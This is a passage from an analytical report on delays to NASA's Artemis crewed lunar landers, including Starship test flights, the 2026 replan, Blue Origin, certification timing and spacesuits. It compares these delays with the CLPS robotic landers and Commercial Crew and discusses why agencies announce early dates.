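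In July 2026 GAO found that SpaceX was more than a year behind its original schedule for the critical design review, the long-duration flight, the propellant transfer and the uncrewed landing. A table in the same report shows no delay or cost growth for the lander over the previous year, because it uses NASA's latest official estimates, which NASA was reviewing but had not yet changed.

### The test flights of 2026

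SpaceX made faster progress after May 2026.

| Flight | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | May | First flight of the new version of the Raptor engine |
| 13 | 24 July | On-target splashdown of the ship, which stayed intact; hard splashdown of the booster |
| 14 | 28 September | First Starship to reach orbit; flight cut short after an engine shutdown |
| 15 | 13–14 November | Second flight to orbit; launch tower catches the ship after about 22.5 hours |

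Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) covers the July flight, which followed an aborted launch attempt eight days earlier. SpaceX later recovered the ship from the Indian Ocean.

Flight 14 nearly failed to reach orbit. One of the ship's six engines shut down early during the climb, and SpaceX announced that it would skip the final burn, then changed its mind about ten minutes later. The ship entered an orbit about 275 kilometres high and released 26 satellites. SpaceX had planned about six orbits but brought the ship down after fewer than two (Foust, 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*). Two of the booster's 33 engines also had problems. NASA officials count the reliability of these Raptor engines among the top risks to the lander.

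SpaceX had once planned for Starship to reach orbit by the end of 2021, and it did so four years and nine months late. The technical gap was smaller than that delay implies, because SpaceX had deliberately kept the first 13 flights below orbit and some of them came very close to it. This makes little difference to the lander's schedule, because the long-duration flight and the propellant transfer both required an orbital flight.

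Flight 15 went better. The booster missed its planned catch and came down in the Gulf of Mexico, but the ship stayed in orbit for most of a day, restarted an engine to leave orbit and returned to Texas, where the tower caught it. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) notes that this was the first catch of a Starship spacecraft. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had put the chance of success at 50 to 60 percent.

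Even so, 22.5 hours is about 1 percent of the 90 days that the lander may have to wait near the Moon. SpaceX had moved several tonnes of oxygen between the tanks of a single Starship, but Space Daily reported in August that it had not attempted to transfer propellant between two ships. It could not have done so on the next two flights either, because there was no other Starship in orbit to dock with. Dinner (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* that Flight 15 was only the second time a Starship had been in orbit. The first had already splashed down in the Pacific.

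SpaceX also needs to launch far more often. Flight 14 came 66 days after Flight 13, and Flight 15 came 46 days after that. In 2021 SpaceX expected to need as many as 14 tankers for one landing, which makes 16 launches with the depot and the lander. At 46 days apart, the last would launch almost 23 months after the first, and propellant would boil away in the meantime. SpaceX therefore has to reuse its vehicles quickly, and catching the ship intact was a step towards that. In September Musk expected to fly a recovered ship and booster again at the end of 2026 or, more likely, early in 2027.

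Musk's forecasts for individual flights have had mixed accuracy. In early August 2026, he expected to launch Flight 14 in about four weeks, at the end of the month, and to catch the ship. The flight took place after about eight weeks, at the end of September, without a catch. He had said later in August that the catch would come "in a few months", and it did.

### Was the baseline conservative?

In June 2024, NASA called its February 2028 baseline date conservative. That date was 17 months after the target for the landing. At the time, NASA expected the propellant transfer test in early 2025. By mid-November 2026, this one test was at least 20 months late, a longer delay than the 17 months between the two dates.

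The intervals SpaceX planned between its tests lead to a similar result. It allowed 9 months between the propellant transfer and the uncrewed landing, and another 14 before the crewed mission, so it had to transfer propellant by March 2026 to be ready in February 2028. Its plan at the beginning of the year scheduled the transfer for March, which left no time for further delay. The table shows what would follow if SpaceX completed the transfer in December 2026.

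| Time allowed after the transfer | Crewed mission |
|---|---|
| 18 months, as in the mid-2024 plan | June 2028 |
| 23 months, as in the 2021 plan | November 2028 |
| 33 months, with the two years NASA programmes have usually needed between a test flight and an operational one | September 2029 |

All three dates are later than the baseline, though two of them would still allow a landing in 2028. The November date would also fall after August 2028, when the delay would reach six months and NASA would have to report it to Congress. SpaceX could beat these dates by shortening the gaps, which its pace since July makes more plausible than it was a year earlier. It could also miss them, since the table assumes that the transfer works in December and that the uncrewed lander succeeds on its first attempt.

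If the lander misses February 2028, that alone won't prove that NASA calculated badly, because dates with a 70 percent chance should be missed about three times in ten. One project can't show whether the percentage was right. The baseline was more cautious than the public target of September 2026, since Starship first reached orbit only at the end of that month. But "conservative" suggests a date with time to spare, and the lander has no spare time after three years of work.

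It may never be possible to judge how accurate the 2023 estimate was. The baseline covers a SpaceX lander for a specific mission, and in February 2026 NASA changed the sequence of missions and added a docking test in Earth orbit. GAO reported in July that NASA was reviewing the lander's cost and schedule and would probably change both. NASA's rules allow a new baseline when a project's content changes. If NASA sets one, auditors could measure the lander's delay from a later date.

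## The 2026 replan for a landing in 2028

In May 2023 NASA chose Blue Origin as the second company to land astronauts on the Moon, giving it a fixed-price contract worth $3.4 billion to develop the Blue Moon Mark 2 lander. Blue Moon would carry its first crew on Artemis V in 2029. SpaceX already had the contract for the first landing, which NASA then planned for December 2025 using Starship. Even if Starship had been a year or two late, Blue Moon would not have been ready to replace it.

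By October 2026 NASA was willing to use Blue Moon for the first landing, in early 2028. That would be 9 to 23 months ahead of the contract date, depending on the month in 2029, and less than five years after NASA signed the contract. Grumman took six years and eight months from contract to landing. At that pace Blue Origin would land a crew in January 2030, and at the 8.5-year average of recent spaceflight programmes, in November 2031. The company had earlier work to draw on in 2023 because NASA had paid it for a lander design in 2020, but it changed that design substantially after losing to SpaceX.

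### Reopening the first landing

NASA began looking for a faster route to a landing in 2025, while SpaceX was losing Starships in tests. In October Sean Duffy, the interim administrator, complained that SpaceX was behind schedule and reopened the competition for the first landing, according to FLYING's *SpaceX, Blue Origin Share New Lunar Landing Profiles*. NASA directed SpaceX and Blue Origin to develop "acceleration approaches", as isstracker.pl's *Revised Artemis lunar lander plans take shape* reports.

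SpaceX defended its progress and offered NASA a "simplified mission architecture". But both companies' plans still relied on a propellant depot in orbit, and the number of tankers needed to fill it was unknown, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX, Blue Origin share new lunar landing profiles*. SpaceX's two most recent launches were 46 days apart. At that pace, cutting 6 of the 14 tankers it once planned would save about nine months.

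The competition may also have given SpaceX a stronger reason to hurry than its fixed price did, because Duffy had made it possible for SpaceX to lose the first landing to another company.

In November 2025, Politico reported on leaked SpaceX documents that put the company's landing no earlier than September 2028, according to IFLScience. A month later, President Trump issued an executive order directing NASA to prioritise a crewed landing in 2028, according to Scientific American. SpaceX's earliest date left at most four months before the end of that year.

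### A docking test before the landing

Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, announced a new sequence of missions on 27 February 2026. Technical problems had already delayed Artemis II, the crewed flight around the Moon, according to Scientific American's *NASA scraps 2027 Artemis III moon landing in favor of 2028 mission*. Artemis II launched on 1 April, about three and a half years after Artemis I.

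| Mission | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis III | First landing | Docking test in Earth orbit, 2027 |
| Artemis IV | Second landing, with a new SLS upper stage | First landing, 2028 |
| Artemis V | Blue Origin's first landing | Second landing, late 2028 |

On the new Artemis III, astronauts in Orion will dock with test versions of one or both landers. NASA has said that the crew may enter at least one of them. The flight could last up to 21 days, with several dockings and undockings, according to NASA's slides for the National Academies. NASA also plans to test an upgraded heat shield when Orion returns.

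NASA cancelled the new upper stage and the more powerful versions of SLS that would have used it, and paused work on the Gateway station, according to CSIS's *What Comes Next for Artemis?*. NASA now wants to build every SLS to the same design and launch one about every ten months. In the briefing, transcribed in Rev's *Artemis Update*, Isaacman said NASA's earlier programmes had averaged a launch about every three months, not every three years.

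### Which changes reduce the risk of delay?

The second lander most clearly reduces the risk of delay, because a serious problem at one company need no longer stop the landing. It does not protect against problems with propellant transfer, SLS, Orion or the spacesuits, which both landers need. CBS News reports that NASA says it will not choose between the landers until testing shows which is the obvious choice. Until then, crews and mission controllers will have to prepare for two very different vehicles. Starship is 52 metres tall with its cabin at the top, while Blue Moon is 16 metres tall with its cabin near the ground.

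Under the old plan, Orion would have first docked with a lander near the Moon, on the landing mission itself. The new plan tests docking earlier, in Earth orbit. If the docking systems or software do not match, NASA will find out while the crew can still get home within hours and engineers have time to make changes.

But the test adds work. Each company has to build and launch a vehicle that will never go to the Moon, which takes engineers' time away from the real lander. After Isaacman testified to Congress in April, *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* (2026) suggested that the landers might struggle to keep up with launches every ten months. The extra work in 2027 is probably worthwhile because it makes a long delay in 2028 less likely.

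The value of cancelling the SLS upper stage is harder to judge. NASA had not planned to use the stage until Artemis IV, so the original landing mission did not depend on it. It would have become a problem for the first landing only because NASA moved that landing to Artemis IV. The mission still needs an upper stage, and NASA had not described the standard replacement when it announced the change. NASASpaceflight (2026) expected difficulty in adapting the rocket's large supply chain and workforce to the new plan.

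Other parts of the announcement changed only names and dates. Isaacman described the change as a decision to "pull in Artemis III to launch in 2027". That is true of the mission now called Artemis III, but the landing moved from June 2027, the last date NASA had formally announced, to 2028. Anyone tracking only the launch date of "Artemis III" would miss the delay. Scheduling a second landing for late 2028 does not make either lander ready sooner, but it gives NASA another chance that year if the first attempt fails or slips.

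When NASA announced 2028 as the new date for landing astronauts, it gave no firm launch dates for either company's uncrewed test landing, which must come first, according to jatan.space's *Everything you should know and track about NASA’s Apollo-style Artemis rejig*.

### From the New Glenn explosion to the October update

Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded in May 2026. The company promised to fly again by the end of the year, and NASA helped it investigate the accident and rebuild its launch pad. Isaacman wanted to launch the first Blue Moon, a smaller cargo lander called Mark 1, on a different rocket, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers* (2026). Switching rockets could keep the cargo flight on schedule, but Blue Origin designed the crewed lander to launch on New Glenn too.

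The explosion illustrated why NASA wants two landers. SpaceX was losing vehicles in 2025, but a year later it reached orbit and caught a Starship at its launch tower, while Blue Origin could not fly.

NASA's date for the docking test moved in both directions over the year.

| Date in 2026 | NASA's expectation for Artemis III |
|---|---|
| 27 February | 2027 |
| 27 April | Late 2027 |
| 26 May | Mid-2027 |
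| August | 2027, with a fuelling rehearsal in November |
| 20 September | Summer 2027 at best, with the fuelling test at the end of the year |
| 23 October | Mid-2027 or summer, with no firm date |

In August Isaacman was "extremely confident" that Artemis III would launch in 2027, SpacePolicyOnline reported in *Isaacman “Extremely Confident” Artemis III Will Launch in 2027* (2026). On 20 September he wrote to NASA's staff that the mission was about three months behind. A launch in summer 2027 would preserve two chances to land in 2028, but he called that timing the "best-case scenario", Sauers reported in *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (2026).

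The same message, which Cowing (2026) published as *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA*, suggests that some of the problems were outside the landers. Isaacman wrote that he and his deputies were pressing suppliers to get valves and steering actuators back on schedule. NASA was also speeding up engine production and making some components itself.

A month later, officials described the mission as on track for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). This is consistent with the three-month delay, because "mid-2027" could cover both the old date and the new one. Wall (2026) noted in *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* that NASA had still not announced a firm launch date. NASA summarised the October plan again on 4 November.

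The "best case" schedule is also tighter than it sounds. If Artemis III launches at the beginning of July 2027, it will fly 15 months after Artemis II. Two more launches at ten-month intervals would put Artemis IV in May 2028 and Artemis V in March 2029, leaving only one landing in 2028. To fit both landings into 2028, NASA would have to average nine months or less between launches. If Artemis III flies at the end of September, arguably still summer, the average drops to seven and a half months. NASA has not yet launched SLS twice within three years.

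### The lander chart of October 2026

NASA published timelines for both landers in October, as Dinner reported in *When will SpaceX and Blue Origin fly to the moon?* (2026). The chart by Steve Creech, the HLS programme manager, runs from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the fourth quarter of 2027 for SpaceX, and one quarter longer for Blue Origin. Each timeline includes the launch of an uncrewed lander to the Moon. Together with NASA's announced dates for Artemis III, the chart implies the following order of work.

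| Quarter | Work due |
|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | SLS fuelling test; New Glenn flies again |
| Q1 and Q2 2027 | Both companies prepare their test landers for Artemis III |
| Q3 2027 | Artemis III, in the best case |
| By the end of Q4 2027 | SpaceX transfers propellant, flies its first tanker for the demonstration and launches its uncrewed lander |
| By the end of Q1 2028 | Blue Origin launches its uncrewed lander; NASA lands the first crew |

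SpaceX had completed two of the chart's milestones by mid-November: the first orbital flight and the first catch of a ship. It still had to catch and reuse a third-version booster, fly from Florida, test its landing legs and transfer propellant between two ships. It also had to finish a flight-like crew compartment, which it calls Cabin One, and demonstrate the airlock.

Blue Origin has more of its rocket left to develop. After New Glenn returns to service, the company plans to introduce a larger version with nine first-stage engines, which requires a new pad and a new building. Its timeline also includes three flights of the Mark 1 cargo lander, qualification of the main engine, assembly of the crew module and the critical design review for the 2028 landing. Mark 1 gives Blue Origin an advantage because the company can learn about landing on the Moon from a smaller vehicle that shares systems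 and manufacturing methods with the crewed lander.

Artemis III could disrupt both timelines. According to Creech, NASA expects all three of the mission's launches to be from Cape Canaveral, so Starship has to start flying from Florida in time. Suppose SLS and each lander have an 80 percent chance of being ready in a given month, and that their problems are independent. The chance that all three are ready is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. If NASA accepts either lander, the chance rises to 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), or 77 percent. NASA can protect the date by flying with one lander, but it then couldn't test the other before choosing between them.

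### How much time is left for certification?

NASA has to certify a lander before astronauts use it. In a statement quoted by IFLScience, the agency said it would review the results of the propellant transfer test and then certify the lander's systems before the crewed mission. An uncrewed landing adds evidence to review and may reveal faults that take time to fix.

The chart shows little time for this. The uncrewed landing depends on most of the other milestones, so it will probably come near the end of each company's timeline. The table gives the months between several possible launch dates for the uncrewed lander and three dates for the crewed landing.

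| Uncrewed lander launches | Crew lands at end of March 2028 | End of June 2028 | End of December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of July 2027 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Start of October 2027 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| End of December 2027 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| End of March 2028 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

SpaceX's original plan allowed 14 months between its uncrewed landing and the crewed mission. Only the two dates in the top right of the table leave that much time, and even those fall short of the two years that NASA programmes have usually needed between a test flight and an operational one.

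Suppose NASA wants to certify the lander's design nine months before the crew launches. A March 2028 launch would require certification by June 2027, before Artemis III and probably before either uncrewed landing. A December 2028 launch would move the deadline to March 2028. NASA would then have three months before that deadline to study the results if SpaceX launched its uncrewed lander on the last day of 2027, and no time if Blue Origin launched on the last day of its timeline.

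NASA could shorten the nine months, because engineers can certify much of a design from ground tests and analysis while the uncrewed mission is still in preparation, leaving only the questions that the flight will answer. But even three months would not fit between an uncrewed landing at the end of 2027 and a crewed launch in early 2028, unless the landing went perfectly and the review began at once. A landing in early 2028 therefore requires one of the companies to beat its own timeline, or NASA to certify the lander with much less evidence than it had planned to collect.

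### Spacesuits

Both landers need the same spacesuits, so having a second lander doesn't protect NASA if the suits are late. NASA was developing the suits itself when it was aiming for a 2024 landing. In 2022 it gave the work for the first landing to Axiom Space, and NASA's Inspector General has since warned that the suits might not be ready until 2031. If that happened, a lander ready in 2028 would wait about three years for suits.

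The warning describes what might happen, and work on the suit is well past the design stage. NASA's slides for the National Academies record a test of the lunar surface suit on 20 January 2026. Artemis III may also let astronauts try the suits in weightlessness. That could expose problems with fit, cooling or life support, but not with walking in lunar gravity or working in abrasive dust.

NASA's February changes do not make the suits arrive sooner. The extra flight lets the agency test them earlier, which lowers the risk of a surprise on the landing mission, but only if Axiom has suits ready in time. If it does not, NASA can fly Artemis III without them and count the docking test as a success, and the suits' first use in space will move to the landing mission.

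### NASA's argument for 2028

Isaacman argued for speed in remarks at Kennedy Space Center that Cowing published as *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*. He pointed out that NASA went from the splashdown of Apollo 7 to the landing of Apollo 11 in nine months, with less technology and no experience beyond low Earth orbit. He blamed later delays on bureaucracy, suppliers' lobbying and programmes that had become too big to fail. He rejected the belief that "more time, more money, and flying less" make missions safer, and he presented the landing as a close race with China.

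The argument for flying more often is a good one. When more than three years pass between launches, experienced people leave and the rest get out of practice. Problems that a flight would have exposed also stay hidden for longer. Frequent flights with smaller steps, such as the docking test, could make the programme both faster and safer.

NASA has also taken practical measures to support the plan, sending its own staff to suppliers and helping Blue Origin recover from the explosion. For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $2.8 billion for the lander contracts, even though it wanted to cut NASA's total budget. Some of the equipment for Artemis IV already exists. The service module for its Orion capsule reached Florida in December 2025, and NASA had begun building the rocket's hydrogen tank before that. The plan's second scheduled landing provides some reserve, much as Apollo 12 did for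 Apollo 11.

The Apollo comparison is weaker than Isaacman suggested. When Apollo 7 landed in October 1968, the lunar module had already flown in space without a crew, nine months earlier, and by Isaacman's account the lander for Apollo 10 had been delivered. Apollo took 18 months to get from its uncrewed lander flight to the first landing. At that pace, SpaceX would land its first crew in the middle of 2029 if it launched its uncrewed lander at the end of 2027. To land a crew by the end of 2028 at the same pace, it would have to launch the uncrewed lander by the beginning of July 2027, around the time of Artemis III.

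The auditors' doubts, from March and July, are more about the landers' delays and unresolved risks to crew safety than about NASA's determination. Starship has since reached orbit, which removes one reason for doubt. However, NASA has also acknowledged the three-month delay to Artemis III since the audits. By mid-November, the propellant transfer had not happened and neither company had made an uncrewed landing.

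On this evidence, a landing in early 2028 looks very unlikely. A landing in late 2028 is possible if Artemis III flies in the summer, at least one company lands without a crew by about the end of 2027, and the suits are ready. Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026), reporting on the October update, described the goal as a return to the surface by the end of 2028, while Creech's slides had the first landing early in the year. A December landing would meet the first target but miss the second by at least eight months.

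## Robotic landers and crew capsules bought at fixed prices

No company has yet landed a crew on the Moon under a fixed-price contract, but NASA has bought two other services this way for long enough to compare promised dates with actual ones. Under Commercial Lunar Payload Services (CLPS), NASA pays companies to carry instruments to the Moon on robotic landers. Three of the four landers that have flown launched more than two years late. Under Commercial Crew, NASA pays SpaceX and Boeing to fly astronauts to the space station. SpaceX's capsule was almost three years late, and Boeing's is still not in service.

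### How NASA orders a delivery to the Moon

NASA started CLPS in 2018 to buy deliveries to the Moon as a commercial service. It approved 14 American companies to compete for individual deliveries, called task orders. The winner designs and owns the lander, buys a rocket launch and takes NASA's instruments to the Moon for a fixed price. Under an approach it called "shots on goal", NASA planned to order two deliveries a year, beginning with cheap instruments that it could accept losing.

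NASA pays by milestone, as it does for the crewed landers. According to NASA OIG, a company can collect up to 90 percent of the price for interim steps, and the last payment depends mostly on whether the mission succeeds.

NASA based the dates on a market survey in 2017 and 2018, which led officials to believe that companies could land on the Moon as early as 2018 or 2019. It therefore asked companies that had never landed anything on the Moon to do so two to three years after each order, far less time than it allows its own projects.

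### Ten orders and one full success

The table covers the ten deliveries NASA ordered between 2019 and 2023. The planned dates are the launch dates in the task orders, as NASA OIG lists them. Most of the current dates come from *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026).

| Lander | Ordered | Planned launch | Actual or current launch | Slip in months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peregrine (Astrobotic) | May 2019 | Sept. 2021 | Jan. 2024 | 28 | Propulsion failure, no landing attempt |
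| IM-1 (Intuitive Machines) | May 2019 | Sept. 2021 | Feb. 2024 | 29 | Landed, then tipped over |
| Orbit Beyond's lander | May 2019 | – | None | – | Company withdrew in July 2019 |
| Masten's lander | April 2020 | Nov. 2022 | None | – | Company bankrupt in July 2022 |
| Griffin-1 (Astrobotic) | June 2020 | Nov. 2023 | Dec. 2026 or Jan. 2027 | About 37 | Not yet flown |
| IM-2 (Intuitive Machines) | Oct. 2020 | Nov. 2022 | Feb. 2025 | 27 | Tipped over, worked for less than a day |
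| Blue Ghost 1 (Firefly) | Feb. 2021 | Sept. 2023 | Jan. 2025 | 16 | Full success |
| IM-3 (Intuitive Machines) | Nov. 2021 | April 2024 | 2027 | At least 33 | Not yet flown |
| Draper's lander | July 2022 | March 2025 | 2027 or later | At least 22 | Not yet flown |
| Blue Ghost 2 (Firefly) | March 2023 | Jan. 2026 | 2027 | At least 12 | Not yet flown |

The four landers that flew slipped by a median of 27.5 months. They took an average of 52.5 months from order to launch, almost twice the 27 months planned.

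Griffin-1 currently has two launch dates. sorae's *月着陸船「グリフィン1」、打ち上げは2027年1月以降に延期か* (2026) reports that a NASA official's slides gave January 2027 as the earliest launch date, while Astrobotic's current owner was still telling investors in November that the launch would be in late 2026.

### The landers that are still waiting

A median of completed deliveries leaves out landers so delayed that they have not yet flown. NASA ordered Griffin-1 eight months before Blue Ghost 1, but Griffin-1 had still not launched almost two years after Blue Ghost 1 did. The median will also never include the two abandoned orders.

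One way to include them is to rank all ten orders by slip, giving each waiting lander the smallest slip it can now have and placing the two abandoned orders last. The first eight slips are then 12, 16, 22, 27, 28, 29, 33 and 37 months, and the median of all ten is 28.5 months. That is only one month more than before, but it is a minimum. If Draper's lander and Blue Ghost 2 end up as late as Griffin-1 is now, the median will be 35 months.

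Using the companies' own estimates for the unfinished landers causes a larger error. In February 2024 NASA OIG calculated an average slip of 14 months for the eight orders still active. Six of those landers had not flown, so their slips were forecasts, with IM-3 expected to be two months late and Blue Ghost 2 on time. The average for the same eight orders is now at least 25 months and can still grow. The audit's average of 44 months from order to launch was too low for the same reason.

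### Why the landers were late

Some of the delays came from ordinary engineering problems at companies building their first lander. Intuitive Machines had to redesign its methane tanks after they failed in testing. Draper's subcontractor, ispace, offered a lander that was too small, then a larger one that still did not meet the requirements.

Other delays came from outside the company. Astrobotic had finished testing Peregrine by January 2023 but then had to wait a year for a new rocket, whose upper stage exploded in a ground test. Despite the long delay, Astrobotic never fired Peregrine's main engines for their full duration before the flight, because of late deliveries and poor test results. Its leading explanation for the failure, however, is a valve that did not close.

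NASA also repeatedly changed its requirements. It moved Peregrine's landing site by about 1,500 kilometres to a place of more scientific interest, and moved IM-1's to the south polar region, which required changes to the lander's temperature control. NASA OIG attributes more than a year of Peregrine's delay to the new site, but the rocket was also not ready that year, so the two causes overlap.

CLPS prices had risen by $208.2 million by February 2024. NASA's own changes caused 82 percent of the increase, and compensation for the pandemic another 13 percent. The companies therefore paid for nearly all of their own technical problems, as they are meant to under fixed-price contracts.

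Masten struggled to expand after winning its CLPS order and could not pay for its rocket launch. When it went bankrupt, NASA had already paid $66.1 million of the $81.3 million price, or 81 percent, for a lander that never flew. NASA OIG concluded that fixed prices suit work with well-defined requirements, experienced contractors, a stable market, and low technical and financial risk, none of which CLPS had.

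### VIPER's three dates and two landers

CLPS was supposed to carry cheap instruments first, but in June 2020, before any CLPS company had flown, NASA ordered the delivery of the Volatiles Investigating Polar Exploration Rover (VIPER). The rover, which will look for water ice near the south pole, cost NASA about $500 million. Astrobotic was to launch it on Griffin in November 2023 for $199.5 million.

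NASA became more cautious after putting an expensive rover on an unproven lander. It paid $91.5 million for closer oversight and three extra tests of the propulsion system, and moved the launch to November 2024. The delay was a full year because VIPER needs to arrive in time for summer at the south pole. Astrobotic also found that the rover and the lander vibrated at similar frequencies, which could have caused excessive shaking during launch. VIPER's design was further along, so NASA paid $27 million to change the lander instead. By early 2024 the price of Astrobotic's contract had reached $322.8 million.

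NASA discontinued VIPER in July 2024, then added it to another company's task order about a year later, according to NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon*. When NASA placed that order, it planned for Blue Origin's Blue Moon Mark 1 to deliver VIPER in late 2027, four years after the original date. That date depends on a lander whose first flight has slipped to early 2027 because of the New Glenn explosion. Keeping VIPER on Griffin, its original lander, would not obviously have been faster, since Griffin has not flown either. Griffin will now carry a commercial rover instead.

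### The same thirty months again

In June 2026 NASA ordered four more deliveries for late 2028, at a total price of nearly $600 million (NASA, 2026). That allows at most 30 months from order to launch, the same as the average NASA allowed for the earlier orders.

The prices have changed much more than the schedules. Astrobotic will receive about $149 million for each of two Peregrine flights, up from an original price of $79.5 million in 2019. Inflation explains part of the rise. According to NASA OIG, CLPS officials had also speculated that companies might raise their prices after Masten's bankruptcy to take less financial risk.

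NASA expects the new landers to be quicker because they will be updated versions of designs that have already flown. That is reasonable, but IM-3 and Blue Ghost 2 also build on landers that have flown, and both have slipped into 2027. In October 2026 Firefly had not yet installed Blue Ghost 2's engines.

NASA has already scaled back its wider plan. In March 2026 it announced nine robotic landings for 2027 and ten for 2028. By October its head of science, Nicky Fox, mentioned only the ten in 2028 and said that NASA would use 2027 to "ramp up". CLPS had by then flown four missions in seven years. NASA is nevertheless increasing its orders, and in November it named eight companies for a follow-on contract, according to SatNews' *NASA Awards $1.3B in Lunar Launch Orders, Names Eight CLPS 2.0 Providers* (2026).

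### Two crew capsules, one in service

In September 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing, for its Starliner capsule, and up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX, for Crew Dragon. GAO describes this program, Commercial Crew, as an earlier use of the approach NASA later took with the lunar lander. Each company had to fly its capsule without a crew and then with one before NASA would certify it for regular service. NASA wanted the capsules certified by 2017 so that it could stop buying seats from Russia.

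Both companies pushed back their dates repeatedly, and by early 2018 they had slipped from 2017 to the beginning of 2019. GAO reported in July 2018 that NASA's own schedule risk analysis showed neither company had any chance of meeting its current date. GAO recommended that NASA include such results in its regular reports to Congress.

| Certification date | Boeing | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 2017 | 2017 |
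| Company's plan in early 2018 | January 2019 | February 2019 |
| Average in NASA's analysis, April 2018 | December 2019 | January 2020 |
| Actual | Not yet certified | November 2020 |

SpaceX was 21 months behind its 2018 plan, and NASA's analysis had predicted 11 months of that delay. The analysis for Boeing was far too optimistic, though it looked pessimistic at the time. Boeing then had several problems that nobody had included in the plan.

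On its first uncrewed test, in December 2019, Boeing's Starliner capsule failed to reach the space station. The repeat flight succeeded in May 2022, 29 months later. On the first crewed flight, in June 2024, some thrusters did not perform as expected and helium leaked. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the two astronauts returned on a SpaceX Dragon in March 2025, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). NASA later classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

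Boeing's next Starliner flight, planned for January 2027, will again carry no crew (Emily B, 2026, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*). NASA hopes to put astronauts on the flight after that, in 2028, but says it is "uncertain" when it will certify the capsule (Wall, 2026, *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*). Even certification in 2028 would come more than ten years after the original deadline.

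Because Commercial Crew never set a baseline date, auditors have no official figure for this delay.

### What a fixed price and a second supplier can do

Fixed prices moved cost risk to the companies but did not make the dates reliable. Boeing has reported more than $2 billion in losses on Starliner, and Masten went bankrupt. A company losing money on a late project has a strong incentive to finish it, but a leaking valve or a rocket that is not ready can still delay it.

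There is also no good evidence that fixed prices caused the delays. NASA bought SLS on cost-plus terms, and the rocket first flew four years after its original baseline date. China's state-run programme called off the launch of its Chang'e-7 lander hours before liftoff in August 2026 and postponed the mission until at least 2027. Space projects run late under many kinds of contract, and the type of contract mostly determines who pays for the delays.

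Having two capsule suppliers helped NASA. If it had chosen only Boeing, which received the larger contract, it would still have no American capsule in regular service to the space station. But a second supplier can't prevent a gap in flights if neither capsule is ready. Neither was from 2017 until 2020, so NASA had to keep buying seats from Russia.

NASA can also change suppliers more easily for astronauts than for cargo. Both capsules can take a crew to the same station, whereas engineers often design an instrument around one lander. After Masten's bankruptcy left MoonRanger, a small rover, without a lander, its team studied what it would take to fly on Starship instead. The rover would need a different way of reaching the surface, new batteries and possibly other redesigned parts. Nearly two years after the bankruptcy, NASA had not decided how to get the rover to the Moon.

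### How a crewed lunar lander differs

A CLPS lander makes a one-way trip, usually with a small load, and NASA can accept losing it. A crewed lander has to be much larger, keep people alive, and take off again. The robotic landers' success rate, one full success in four flights, would be unacceptable for a crew. NASA therefore needs far more evidence before it lets a crewed lander fly, and collecting it takes time.

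Crew capsules carry people, but only to Earth orbit, from which they can return within hours. The capsules do not need propellant from other spacecraft. Boeing and SpaceX launched their capsules on rockets that were already flying, while SpaceX and Blue Origin are still developing the rockets for their landers.

The two lander companies have much more money than the small CLPS firms, so neither is likely to fail because it cannot pay for a launch. NASA also gives them more help and has a strong interest in getting at least one of them to the Moon.

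Crewed lunar landers have less protection against a failed test than the crew capsules had. After Starliner's first uncrewed flight went wrong, Boeing could take 29 months to repeat it because SpaceX was almost ready to fly astronauts. NASA's October chart allows SpaceX to launch its uncrewed lander as late as the end of 2027. If a company launches that late and the test fails, it will have at most a year to recover before the end of 2028, and the other company may not have landed either.

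## Why agencies and bidders announce early dates

Grumman, Boeing, SpaceX and the small companies in NASA's robotic programme worked under different contracts and presidents, with very different budgets. Almost all of them ran late. If the forecasting errors were random, about half of these spacecraft would have been ready early.

There are five main explanations. They overlap, and a single date can have several causes.

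| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Planners believe their early dates, while outsiders expect later ones | Robotic landers promised in two to three years | Starship's two dates in 2024 |
| Strategic misrepresentation | People who need approval give dates they don't expect to meet | NASA's use of the 2024 goal to ask for money | Boeing's capsule dates, years after it won the contract |
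| Bidding | Dates are too early where companies compete | Robotic landers | Altair, which never had a builder |
| Budgets | Dates depend on money that never arrives | Altair | Apollo |
| Politics | Dates fall within a president's term or before a rival's landing | The 2024 goal | Constellation's 2020 date |

### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the "planning fallacy", in which people confidently expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. In their account, planners tend to use information about the task itself, such as its steps, and neglect information about how long similar tasks took.

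Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested this on university students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). In their first study, they telephoned 37 students who were finishing a thesis and asked each for three forecasts of the submission date. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

| Forecast | Average forecast, in days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
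| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 64 percent longer than their best estimates. The true figure was higher, because the average leaves out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. Although the forecasts were too early, they were informative, since students who predicted a later date usually finished later.

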